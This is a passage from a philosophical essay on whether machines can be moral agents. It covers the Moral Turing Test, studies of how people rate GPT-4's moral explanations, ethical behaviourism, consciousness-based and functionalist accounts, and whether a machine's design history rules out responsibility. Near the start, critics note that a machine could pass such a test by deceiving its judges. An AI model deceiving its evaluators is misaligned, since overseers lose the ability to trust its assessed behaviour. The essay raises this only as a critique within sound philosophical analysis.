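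A machine whose answers were noticeably better than a person's would fail this test, because the judges could pick it out. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore also proposed a *comparative* test, in which the judges decide whether the machine or the person is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

Critics object that both versions rely on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning. Comparison with people may also set the standard too low. For example, a reminder robot that never tires should perhaps miss fewer dangerous refusals than a nurse at the end of a night shift. These critics prefer verification, which means designing a system so that people can follow its reasoning and use it to predict reliably what the system will do.

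Verification can cover more situations than testing, because a proof can include situations that nobody has tested. It also lets assessors examine the process behind a machine's behaviour, which the Moral Turing Test deliberately leaves out. But it would not settle whether that process amounts to moral agency. For example, a developer could verify every answer in a table of stored answers without showing that looking them up makes a machine a moral agent.

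The test continues to have supporters. Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends it, and answered criticism in a further article in 2025.

### What people made of GPT-4's moral explanations

For more than 20 years, the Moral Turing Test was mainly a thought experiment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first systematic version, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Of the 299 US adults who completed the survey, 286 remained after the team excluded those who failed attention and comprehension checks.

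The participants read ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an action was or was not wrong. Five of the actions were harmful, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, GPT-4 wrote one passage and a philosophy undergraduate wrote the other. The researchers used GPT-4's first answer, with a limit of 600 characters, but picked the best student answer for each action from a group of 68 students.

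In the first part, the participants did not know that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it. They compared the passages on ten qualities. The researchers scored each quality from −10, if a participant preferred GPT-4 in all ten pairs, to +10, if she always preferred the student. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for agreement, −1 for both virtue and trustworthiness, and 0 for compassion. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but not overwhelming. A participant with the median score for virtue chose GPT-4 in just one more pair than the student.

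The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The median participant was right seven times out of ten, and 80% were right more than half the time. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a passage about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. GPT-4 therefore met the comparative standard but failed the test of being indistinguishable from a human. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's passages because they seemed better, although about 70% of participants mentioned differences in word choice, and just as many mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'.

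A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style. If this is right, the participants may have rewarded good prose as much as good moral reasoning.

There seems to be no direct replication with a newer model, but there are related experiments. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked thirty people and two older models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family for a yes-or-no verdict on each of 60 scenarios and a reason for it. Another 153 people then judged whether a selection of the answers came from a person or a machine, with a bonus of five cents for each correct identification. They were right 64% of the time when the machine answers came from the older model, and 71% of the time when they came from the more advanced one. If this pattern held generally, more advanced models could be more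 likely to fail a test of imitation.

The participants tended to agree more with the human answers in scenarios without moral stakes. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the models, though this was significant only for the more advanced model. They were also less likely to agree with an answer if they believed it came from a machine, whether or not it did. This might be prejudice, or they might have thought that machines answer without understanding. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither would show that the process behind an answer matters.

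Changing the style did not completely hide the models. In Garcia, Qian and Palminteri's *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier version of the study, 77 people judged machine answers that the researchers had shortened and given a few typing errors. They still identified the source more often than chance.

A model has also been compared with a specialist, which is a more demanding comparison than one with students. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports that people saw the model's moral expertise as comparable to the ethicist's.

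These studies are useful evidence about how people perceive machine-written moral arguments, but they provide little evidence about whether the models are moral agents. The participants in Aharoni's experiment judged explanations of why other people's actions were wrong. They never saw GPT-4 make a decision that affected anyone, and they could not ask it anything. They judged only ten fixed passages, so a machine that had stored those passages and nothing else would have received the same ratings.

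### How far can more testing go?

Wider testing is the obvious response to the coverage gap, and statistics can show how much assurance it provides. Suppose a robot correctly handles 1,000 refusals, randomly sampled from those it will face in future. If its true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of it making no mistakes in the sample would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An assessor could therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. A company whose robots handle 10,000 refusals a year could still expect up to 30 mistakes annually.

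The assumption of a random sample is hard to satisfy. Situations often go untested because they are rare, and some of the most dangerous ones are rare. In the care home, the 24 unseen cases might include a confused patient who refuses a heart drug but gives a reason that sounds sensible. Testing a robot on a thousand ordinary refusals would do little to help predict how it would respond to him.

In adversarial testing, people search for the cases a machine is most likely to get wrong. They might combine features that rarely occur together, or change details that should make no difference, such as the order of the options. Passing a determined search like this is better evidence than a long record of easy cases. But testers can only try what they think of, and a machine may respond to something none of them considered.

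Testing also gives some indirect information about the process. A table that stores an answer for each expected situation will fail when testers invent enough new ones, so a robot that passes must be doing something else. But if two machines give the same verdict in every situation, comparing their verdicts cannot show whether they reach them differently. At most, an assessor could learn how each machine works through experiments that modify it, as with the eleventh feature. She would still need an argument that the difference matters morally.

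### We don't inspect each other's brains

Another reply is that people treat one another as moral agents without examining anyone's brain, so it would be unfair to demand more of machines. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think people should verify explicit ethical agents much as they evaluate each other, by continually assessing the agents' behaviour and refining their theories about it. Coeckelbergh observes that we work out what other people think by empathising with them and imagining ourselves in their place.

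This reply is right that we use behaviour as evidence, but behaviour is stronger evidence when we already know something about the process behind it. Other people have brains like ours and grew up in roughly similar ways, so when someone hears that a patient is in danger and rushes to help, the best explanation is usually that she has thoughts and concerns like ours. When a network trained on carers' verdicts alerts the nurse, another good explanation is that its makers adjusted it until its verdicts matched the carers'. The network may still have concerns, but the same behaviour is weaker evidence of them, and imagining ourselves in its place could easily mislead us.

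The comparison with other people also helps less with the coverage gap than it may seem to. We can often guess how a kind and sensible nurse would behave in a situation she has never faced, because we have known many people and have some idea of how they go wrong. Machines can fail in less familiar ways. For example, a machine might change its answer to a dilemma because someone had relabelled the options, which few nurses would do.

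The reply does not rule out a moral difference between machines that behave alike but work differently, because behaviour can be good evidence of moral agency without being all there is to it. If surgeons discovered that a colleague had a huge table of stored answers instead of a brain, most people would want to reconsider their opinion of him, even if he had always behaved well.

### Ethical behaviourism

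In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), John Danaher gives the most developed defence of relying on behaviour, a view he calls *ethical behaviourism*. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves in roughly the same way as a being that we agree has significant moral status, we should grant the robot the same status.

Danaher thinks that a being's behaviour is sufficient to justify believing that it has something like the capacity to suffer, on which moral status may ultimately depend. He does not claim that inner states are unreal or unimportant. Other evidence, such as what the being is made of or where it came from, could not by itself override the evidence of its behaviour. He interprets behaviour broadly, to include the observable workings of a brain as well as speech and movement.

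If observable activity inside a machine counts as behaviour, ethical behaviourism is less opposed to process-based accounts than its name suggests. A developer who opens the files can then see that the robot with stored answers and the robot with weighted duties behave differently. The process gap shrinks to what is still in dispute when two machines also match on the inside, mainly consciousness and other mental states. If behaviour means only what the patient's daughter can see, the gap does not shrink, and Danaher's argument gives her a reason to act as if it did not matter.

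Danaher defends the view for moral status, which concerns whether we can wrong a robot, not whether a robot can do wrong. Someone could extend it by arguing that we should treat a machine as a moral agent if it behaves roughly as human moral agents do. But mistakes about moral agency have different consequences from mistakes about moral status. If we wrongly grant a robot moral status, we may waste some effort protecting something that cannot suffer, whereas wrongly denying it could mean tolerating cruelty. This is a reason to be generous about moral status when the evidence is uncertain. The case for being generous about moral agency is much weaker, because if we wrongly treat a robot as responsible, people may blame it for harm that its makers should have prevented.

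## What do process-based accounts require inside the agent?

Anyone who denies that the robot with stored answers is a moral agent has to say what it lacks. Philosophers have suggested several things, from a special kind of intention to the ability to feel pain. Most of these belong to the standard view, but they differ in what an assessor would have to find, and for some she would have very little to look for.

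### An intending to act

According to Behdadi and Munthe's summary, Johnson's conditions for action include beliefs, desires and other intentional states. In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) singles out one of the other states, an "intending to act".

In Johnson's example, John and Jack both believe that a woman called Mary is about to do something reprehensible. Both want to stop her and have a gun within reach, but only John shoots. Their identical beliefs and desires cannot explain the difference. Johnson attributes it to John's intending to act, which she traces to his freedom, and she thinks morality makes sense only for beings that have this freedom.

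Johnson accepts that computers meet her other four conditions, because their internal states cause outward behaviour that can help or harm people. She also grants them a kind of intentionality, because their designers have set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. She therefore calls them "moral entities" and wants people to evaluate the designer, the device and the user together. If a child steps on a landmine years after a battle, the mine explodes without anyone's help, but the intentions of its designers and the soldiers who laid it explain why it is there and why it explodes. She takes the same view of a program that learns how to break into other computers.

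Some computer systems are non-deterministic, which might seem to give them the freedom that Johnson requires. She replies that we have "no way of knowing" whether they are non-deterministic in the way that matters morally, which she admits is mysterious even in people. This seems right, since a care robot that tossed a coin before each alert would be no closer to being a moral agent. But if we can't know whether a machine has this freedom, we can't conclude, as Johnson does, that computers can never be moral agents by themselves.

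Her stronger conclusion may rest on the landmine comparison, since she says that even a learning program learns only as people programmed it to. But this argument is about where the machine came from, and would apply whatever the machine had inside it.

### Free choice and knowledge of right and wrong

Himma describes two capacities that he says people generally regard as necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency. One is free choice, which requires at least that the agent directly causes its own behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, he has not freely chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which requires four abilities:

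- forming and using moral concepts, such as "wrong" and "permissible"
- grasping basic moral principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally if they have done nothing to warrant it
- identifying the facts that make a rule relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head
- applying the rules correctly to clear cases, such as setting fire to a person.

Himma also connects rationality with deliberation. He thinks people are rational agents and dogs are not, because only people can deliberate on reasons.

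An assessor could test much of this by describing unfamiliar situations to a machine and checking whether it picks out the relevant facts and applies the right rule. But Himma thinks that both capacities presuppose consciousness, and Semler reports that Himma makes the same claim about deliberation and understanding. If Himma is right, a machine could pass every test and still fail to qualify, because the tests would not show whether it is conscious.

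His main argument for requiring consciousness is that praise and censure make no sense without pride and shame. But people also blame someone to demand an explanation or compensation, and these demands depend less on what the wrongdoer feels. Semler similarly replies that an unfeeling agent could still deserve praise, even if some ways of praising it would be out of place.

### Actions that begin in the agent

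Aristotle held that an action is voluntary if it originates in the agent, rather than in outside force, and the agent knows the particulars of what he is doing. *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) argues that moral agents are beings that can act voluntarily, and that machines cannot.

They think machines fail both parts of the definition. A machine has no will of its own, and its power, goals and instructions all come from outside. It also doesn't understand what its activity is for. They conclude that a machine's behaviour is closer to involuntary, because its algorithm forces it from outside and it operates without knowledge.

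On this account, intentions affect whether an action is good. Someone who gives money to the poor out of generosity acts well, while someone who does it as a publicity stunt does not. Sison and Redín think it makes no sense to evaluate a machine this way. It can be useful or useless as a tool, but any moral praise or blame belongs to the people behind it.

Two of their other requirements are easier to check. They hold that moral agency covers every domain of life, so a machine that only handles medication would not qualify, however well it did that job. They also think that an agent that cannot behave badly is probably not acting voluntarily. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues take a similar view, denying that a machine is an explicit ethical agent if someone can guarantee its good behaviour.

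The weak point is the claim that everything in a machine comes from outside. People get their energy from food and many of their first goals from their biology and their parents, so they would fail too if an external source were enough to disqualify an agent. Sison and Redín can answer that human desires belong to a living, rational being, since they argue that moral agency depends on a particular biological and psychological basis. This explains the difference, but it also means an assessor hardly needs to study how a machine works, because knowing that it is a machine is enough to decide.

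### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that the idea of a zombie as a moral agent is incoherent. A zombie might give to charity or betray a friend, but it would not feel empathy or guilt. She also argues that algorithms resemble zombies in some of the tasks they perform.

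Her main argument has three premises:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A being that does not value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
3. A being that does not feel anything cannot value anything.

It follows that a being that feels nothing is not a moral agent. Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the person's struggle is not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. The robot does not know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve the person's discomfort. A moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, but it need not have felt every kind of pain. People who have never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour.

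If Véliz is right, Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same class, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without being able to feel. She also rejects the kind of autonomy that Floridi and Sanders require, pointing out that tornadoes also operate without human help. In her view, the kinds of autonomy that matter are governing oneself and responding to reasons.

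Some of Véliz's evidence is about what algorithms can visibly do. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that an algorithm targeting vulnerable people with adverts for poor-quality colleges cannot decide to quit. The first point was more convincing in 2021, because a nurse can now change a language-model assistant's advice by telling it why a patient refused a drug. Véliz could reply that the nurse has only supplied another input. But a zombie would respond to persuasion exactly as a person does, so this behaviour could not settle the matter for her, and her argument depends on the third premise.

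Véliz considers the objection that a machine is a moral agent if it behaves like one in every relevant way. One of her replies is that programmers can only give an algorithm stand-ins for moral reasons. A rule against making people cry might usually prevent suffering, but it would go wrong when a child needed a vaccination. This is a good reason not to rely on real algorithms in unfamiliar situations, but it does not apply to zombies, which by definition would handle the vaccination as people do.

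Her other reply, which she considers more important, is that if people blame algorithms, those who design and use them will escape responsibility. This does not show that feeling is part of moral agency, because a belief can have bad effects and still be true.

### Can an agent respond to reasons without feeling anything?

Véliz's critics can agree with her that moral agents must respond to moral reasons. The most detailed recent case against her further requirement is Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, which appeared online in June 2025. Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz co-supervised, accepts that information must be available to an agent's memory and reasoning, but denies that the agent needs to have any experiences. The argument examines four capacities in turn:

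1. **Action.** To act intentionally, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions, but it need not feel them. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to take her passport to Zurich, though there is nothing it is like for her to have that belief.
2. **Moral concepts.** An agent that had never felt pain would not know what pain is like. It could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they act, and that causing it is bad. People rely on a similar concept when they think about someone else's pain.
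3. **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** Suppose Aleks's quickest route home would injure a bystander. He has to notice this, treat it as a reason against taking that route, and be able to change his decision because of it. Feelings often help people do these things, but they can also lead people astray, and there are other ways to do them.
4. **Moral understanding.** Someone could follow a moral rulebook without understanding it. An agent that understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation, put it in its own words and apply it to similar cases. These are abilities to reason and use concepts, so Semler thinks they do not require feeling.

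An assessor can test the last two steps. She could change the reasons in a case and see whether the machine's decision changes, or ask it to explain a verdict and then apply that explanation to another case. Passing would not be conclusive, since a large enough lookup table could also contain the explanations, but Semler's conditions at least connect moral agency to abilities that people know how to look for.

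In Semler's examples, people lack one particular experience. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and someone who doesn't know what an octopus's suffering is like can see why it is wrong to harm an octopus. Véliz can reply that these people have all felt some pain or fear, and may be drawing on it. Semler accepts that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that the argument is therefore partly speculative.

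Psychopaths may be the nearest real case, although they are conscious. Véliz argues that their lack of remorse and sympathy leaves them unable to appreciate morality, even when they are highly intelligent. Semler suggests instead that psychopaths may understand morality but be bad moral agents, or that they may not be moral agents because they have trouble governing their own behaviour. The example cannot show which view is right, because psychopaths differ from other people in several ways at once.

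The deepest disagreement is about motivation. Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. Her view is compatible with Semler's point that people do not do everything for their own pleasure. She can say that people care about others for those others' sake, but that they could not care about anything without feelings.

Semler's better reply is that a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not anyone feels it. An unfeeling agent could then want other people to be well off. Véliz would probably say that this state functions like a desire even though nothing matters to the agent. It is hard to see how an experiment could settle this, because the two sides could agree about everything the state does. Semler has shown that those who require consciousness need a better argument, but not that they are wrong.

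Dropping the requirement would not make today's machines moral agents. In the January 2025 thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler argues that the language models and other learning systems of the time could not act intentionally because they lacked mental states. They also had only minimal moral competence, which moral agency requires in greater measure.

### If nobody can check, can it be a requirement?

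In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) rejects requirements about internal states because none of us could verify that anyone else met them, which is the problem of other minds. He proposes a functionalist account instead, and holds that a machine could be responsible for something even if nobody could punish it.

Tollon's premise is hard to dispute, but it does not follow that these states are unnecessary. Before genetic testing, people often could not verify who a child's father was. They relied on indirect evidence and sometimes got it wrong, but who the father was did not depend on that evidence. The same argument would also imply that someone can be in pain without feeling anything, since nobody can directly observe another person's pain either, and few people would accept that conclusion.

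A functionalist could answer that moral agency, unlike fatherhood, is a status that people give one another for practical purposes, and that a condition nobody can apply is useless for those purposes. This argument is better, but people can apply a condition without being certain that someone meets it, as courts do when they decide whether a defendant intended to cause harm. The argument is strongest where there is hardly any evidence either way, which is rare with other people but could easily be the case with a sophisticated machine.

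The problem also affects some conditions much more than others. A developer might make progress in finding out whether part of a robot works like a belief, but it is far less clear how she could look for feelings or for the freedom that Johnson describes.

Where the problem applies, it is difficult to rule machines out as well as in. Véliz accepts that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says she cannot prove it of rocks either, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms can feel. This is reasonable for the reminder robots, since nothing about them suggests that they feel anything. It would be less reasonable for a machine that resembled people much more closely, and Véliz allows that caution might then be appropriate.

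### Functional equivalents of belief and desire

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn takes a middle position. She starts from an idea that goes back to Hume: a reason for action combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", such as a desire, towards something that is not yet the case. Someone might go to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes the library has a copy. A moral reason has the same structure. It could combine the judgment that increasing happiness is good with the belief that a donation would increase it.

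Misselhorn thinks an artificial moral agent needs internal states that play the roles of belief and desire. These can be "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which involve no experience and get their meaning from the people who program and use the machine.

This is more demanding than Dennett's intentional stance, which Moor used to defend his tests. Misselhorn objects that the stance treats the machine as a black box and makes it too easy to count as a moral agent. But she also thinks it would be far too demanding to require a machine to reproduce the computational structure that some cognitive scientists attribute to human thought.

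Misselhorn accepts that her functional moral agents cover mainly the cognitive side of morality, usually in one narrow domain. She also thinks they are not responsible for what they do, because responsibility requires free will and genuine intentionality. She and Véliz could therefore agree on how a care robot works and that only people are to blame for its mistakes, but disagree about whether to call it a moral agent.

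An assessor would also have to decide how closely a quasi-belief must resemble a belief. When a nurse believes a patient is in danger, she may worry, call a doctor, change her plans for the evening and remember the incident next week. In the robot with weighted duties, the corresponding state only changes a score. Misselhorn accepts that machines have at most some of the functional relations found in people, and that the comparison depends on which version of functionalism one adopts. The assessor has to make and defend a choice before she can classify anything, as she does with Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction.

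### Sorting the robots by what is inside them

The table shows how the three care-home robots would probably fare under each condition.

| Condition | Stored answers | Weighted duties | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freely formed intending to act | No | No | No |
| Free choice and moral knowledge, both with consciousness | No | No | No |
| A will, and knowledge of what the action is for | No | No | No |
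| The capacity to feel | No | No | No |
| Responding to moral reasons and understanding them | No | Partly | Unclear, but no understanding |
| States that work like beliefs and desires | No | Arguably | Unknown |

The accounts in the first four rows put very different machines in the same class, which was the objection to observable-feature schemes. This is strange for accounts that are supposed to take process seriously. Their supporters would not need to open the robots' files to classify them.

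The robots do differ in the last two rows. In the robot with weighted duties, one part records that missing the dose would be dangerous, and another specifies how much preventing harm matters. Together they produce the alert, and the makers can change each one separately. This is roughly how a belief and a desire combine. The table of stored answers has no such parts. The developer might eventually find something similar to a belief or desire in the trained network, but if she found nothing, she might have looked in the wrong way.

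None of the robots shows moral understanding. They cannot follow an explanation of why an alert would be wrong, or give one in their own words. They would also struggle to show that they can identify the relevant facts, as Himma requires, because their makers did most of that work when choosing the ten features.

The more demanding accounts better explain how people respond when something goes wrong. If a nurse ignores a dangerous refusal, the patient's daughter can ask her why and expect her to understand what she did wrong. If a robot does the same, the daughter will probably complain to the care home. Johnson, Himma and Véliz can explain this difference because they connect moral agency to the capacities that make it sensible to hold someone to account. Floridi's criteria explain it less easily, since an email filter can meet them without understanding anything.

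The drawback is that the verdicts are often all-or-nothing, and it may be impossible to reach one for a sophisticated machine. Véliz's condition would exclude a far more capable machine as firmly as a robot with a table if neither could feel, and there is no agreed way to find out whether the more capable one could. Misselhorn's condition can be met to different degrees, and a developer can at least begin to check it, but she achieves this by leaving responsibility out of her account. Semler tries to combine conditions that come in degrees with an agent that can deserve blame, but would have to persuade people who think blame makes no sense without feeling.

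## Does it matter how a machine came to behave as it does?

Some philosophers think a machine could now have beliefs, feelings and an understanding of moral reasons and still not be a moral agent, because of how it got them. On this view, if two machines behave and work alike, one could be a moral agent and the other not, just because their pasts differ. A requirement about a machine's past is called a *history condition*.

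### Tables that a program can rewrite

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They use Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction to compare the user's view of a program with the designer's. In their account, a table controls what the program does. Roughly, the program cannot change an "unmodifiable" table, can change parts of a "modifiable" one, and can rewrite all of a "fully modifiable" one.

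Grodzinsky and colleagues in effect let the designer's view decide whether a program is a moral agent. From that view, an unmodifiable table distinguishes a program from a human being. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. Floridi reached a more relative verdict about the matchbox machine MENACE, counting it as an agent at one level but not at another.

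They also consider a program with a fully modifiable table. The program can learn and have intentions, in special senses of both words, and it meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They conclude that even such a program's designer keeps strong moral responsibility.

The verdict on unmodifiable tables doesn't depend on history, since a developer could check today whether a program can change its table. History matters more once a program has rewritten everything its designer wrote, because only the past would then connect her to it. But that connection bears on the designer's responsibility, not the program's. Someone who trains a child to steal is to blame for the thefts, though the child may come to share the blame as he grows up. We would need a further argument to show that a machine's past can disqualify the machine itself as a moral agent.

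### Ann, Beth and the brainwashers

Hakli and Mäkelä offer such an argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) and develop it in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They observe that sceptics usually pick a capacity that robots lack and call it necessary for responsibility, and that engineers then promise to build it into the next robot. To avoid this exchange, they suppose that a robot has every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt those that reasons best support. They think it might still not be responsible for what it does.

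They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought carefully about her own life, and she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to identify Ann's values and brainwashers to instil those values in Beth and erase any that compete with them. Beth now enjoys working as hard as Ann does, and she fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although the two no longer differ psychologically in any relevant way.

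Hakli and Mäkelä think programming a robot is more like what happened to Beth than like the way people normally acquire their values. Beth, unlike the robot, had values of her own to lose, but Mele argues that this isn't essential. If a devil created someone with values she could not get rid of, those values would be compelled even though they replaced no earlier ones.

The argument can be set out as follows:

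1. An agent is morally responsible for an action only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree, in performing it.
2. An agent is not autonomous in performing an action that stems from a compelled goal, meaning one that the agent cannot shed and did not arrange to have.
3. Every robot has at least one goal that its makers gave it, because otherwise it would have no motive to do anything, including learn.
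4. The robot cannot shed this goal and did not arrange to have it.
5. Everything the robot does, including whatever it learns to do, stems from this goal.
6. Therefore, the robot is not morally responsible for anything it does.

Learning doesn't help, given the third and fifth premises. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. Its behaviour may surprise its makers, but they chose the reward. Better engineering could not answer the argument either, and *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* treats it as an objection in principle to holding AI systems responsible.

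The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Hakli and Mäkelä grant that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt better ones. They contrast robots with an imagined son of a soldier, who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later regrets the killing and becomes a peace activist. If the robot can reflect as well as he can, it may be able to give up its original goal. If it can't reflect that well, it lacks an ability he has, and a developer might discover this by examining the robot as it is now. In either case, the robot's past is a weaker reason to disqualify it than the argument suggests.

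They could reply that the makers also engineered the standards the robot uses when it reflects. The robot's approval of its own goals would then be worth no more than Beth's approval of her new life. This is a better argument, because it relies only on where the standards came from. But people don't choose their first standards either, so anyone making this argument needs to explain how engineering differs from growing up.

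### Building a person to order

Machines have more in common with the agents in *design cases*, where someone creates an agent so that it will later do a particular thing. The best known is Mele's zygote argument. Diana, a goddess in a universe where earlier events determine everything, wants a certain event to occur in 30 years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, and uses this knowledge to assemble, in a woman, a zygote that will grow into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks rationally and with excellent self-control, decides to act, and brings about the event.

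*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote formed in the ordinary way. Many people will think Ernie is not responsible for his action, or less responsible than Bernie. Some philosophers explain cases like Beth's by saying the manipulator bypassed the victim's control over her own attitudes. This explanation can't account for Ernie's case, because he had no control to bypass when Diana made him.

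Derk Pereboom makes a related point with a series of cases about a Professor Plum. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes one in which neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning so selfish that he decides to kill a man called White. In another, they program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. Pereboom thinks it can't matter whether they intervened a few seconds or 40 years before the killing.

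These cases come from a debate about human free will. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do. Their opponents reply that Ernie and Plum are not responsible, and that an ordinary person in a deterministic world does not differ from them in any way that matters. They conclude that nobody in such a world is responsible. Anyone who uses a design case to exclude robots but not people therefore has to find a relevant difference between robots and people.

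*Mele's Digital Zygote* uses the case to examine the developers of neural networks, focusing on the intuition that Diana is the one to blame. That intuition fits Grodzinsky and colleagues' conclusion that designers stay responsible. However, Diana foresees exactly what Ernie will do, while the developer of a neural network often can't foresee its decisions.

### Hard-line and soft-line replies

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) sorts compatibilist replies using two labels from Michael McKenna. On a *hard-line* reply, the manipulated or designed agent is responsible. On a *soft-line* reply, it is not, because its history differs from an ordinary person's in a way that matters.

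Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson take the hard line about everyone. For Frankfurt, a person is responsible for an action if he identifies with what moves him to act, however he came to be that way. Responsibility on this theory depends only on present capacities, so Beth is as responsible as Ann. McKenna finds that conclusion jarring, and it is the main drawback of leaving history out.

John Martin Fischer takes the soft line on manipulated adults and the hard line on designed agents. He thinks Plum is not responsible if neuroscientists interfere with his reasoning when he is an adult, because the reasoning that leads to the killing isn't his own. If they programmed him at the start of his life, Fischer thinks the reasoning is Plum's own, even though they chose it.

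Others also take the soft line about design. According to *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2*, Herdova argues that Ernie is Diana's tool, whereas ordinary people in a deterministic world are nobody's tools. Signs that an agent is a tool include another agent secretly ensuring how it acts, without its consent, or having a vested interest in its acting that way.

Gudmunsen adapts an account by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, in which the *causal source* of an action is the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. When someone travels home, the source is usually her decision to go, because in most circumstances she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. Diana's choices are more strongly connected to what Ernie does than his own deliberation is. Gudmunsen holds that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if the causal source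 is another agent's action.

The restriction to agents has an awkward consequence if Beth instead acquires Ann's values by passing through a freak electrical field. Mele thinks this would undermine her autonomy just as the brainwashing did. Gudmunsen accepts that it would not, and compares the change to the luck of being born in one country rather than another. But Beth would have lost the same values just as suddenly and with no more say. The dean's involvement gives her someone to blame, but it is hard to see why it should affect whether the new values are hers.

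The replies place very different demands on anyone who wants to build a responsible machine:

| View | Is Ernie responsible? | What the builder would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only present capacities matter (Frankfurt, Watson) | Yes | Give the machine the right capacities by any method |
| An agent's way of reasoning must be its own (Fischer) | Yes | Give it the right capacities at the start, and not override them later |
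| The agent must not be someone's tool (Herdova) | No, or less so | Avoid building it to serve anyone's purposes |
| No other agent may be the causal source (Gudmunsen) | No | Make evolution or chance the source of its actions |
| No determined agent is responsible (Pereboom) | No | At least ensure that earlier events do not determine what it does |

Under Fischer's view, a company could design a responsible robot but perhaps not retrain it freely, since overwriting the values of a robot that was already responsible would resemble what the dean did to Beth. Herdova's condition would be hard to meet commercially, because few companies would pay to build a robot unless they had a vested interest in how it acts.

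Gudmunsen considers several ways for designers to meet the causal-source condition and rejects most of them. Designers who pick a robot's desires at random from a list still wrote the list, and those who program it to choose its own purpose still decide what it can sense and do. Desires generated entirely at random might satisfy the condition but would probably not produce a coherent agent. Gudmunsen therefore favours letting artificial agents evolve, but thinks that current machine-learning methods, probably including those that engineers call evolutionary, leave the designer as the source.

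Evolving software may not remove the designer either. Gudmunsen suggests, as a borderline case, that people designed dogs through selective breeding. A company that bred software for obedience over ten thousand generations would seem to control the result at least as much as a dog breeder does. To meet the condition, the company would have to give up control over which agents survive, and it would then have little assurance that the survivors would be good.

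### Is programming like bringing up a child?

Any history condition for machines faces the same objection as Sison and Redín's account, that people get their first goals from outside too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the problem is the way the robot's character was determined, not the fact that something outside the robot determined it. Gudmunsen points out that this doesn't meet the objection, because Hakli and Mäkelä still have to say how engineering differs from an ordinary childhood.

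One difference is that parents have only partial control over their children. Teachers, friends and chance also influence children, who often reject what their parents tell them. Gudmunsen thinks other people are the causal source of some of what a typical adult does, such as certain habits and tastes, but not enough of it to stop her being responsible in general. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth would probably fail the condition.

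If control is what matters, it doesn't neatly separate people from machines. Suppose a developer trains a robot on the verdicts of many carers who disagree with one another, and has little idea what it will do in new cases. Suppose also that two parents decide everything their daughter reads and whom she may meet. By that standard, the daughter's history could be worse than the robot's.

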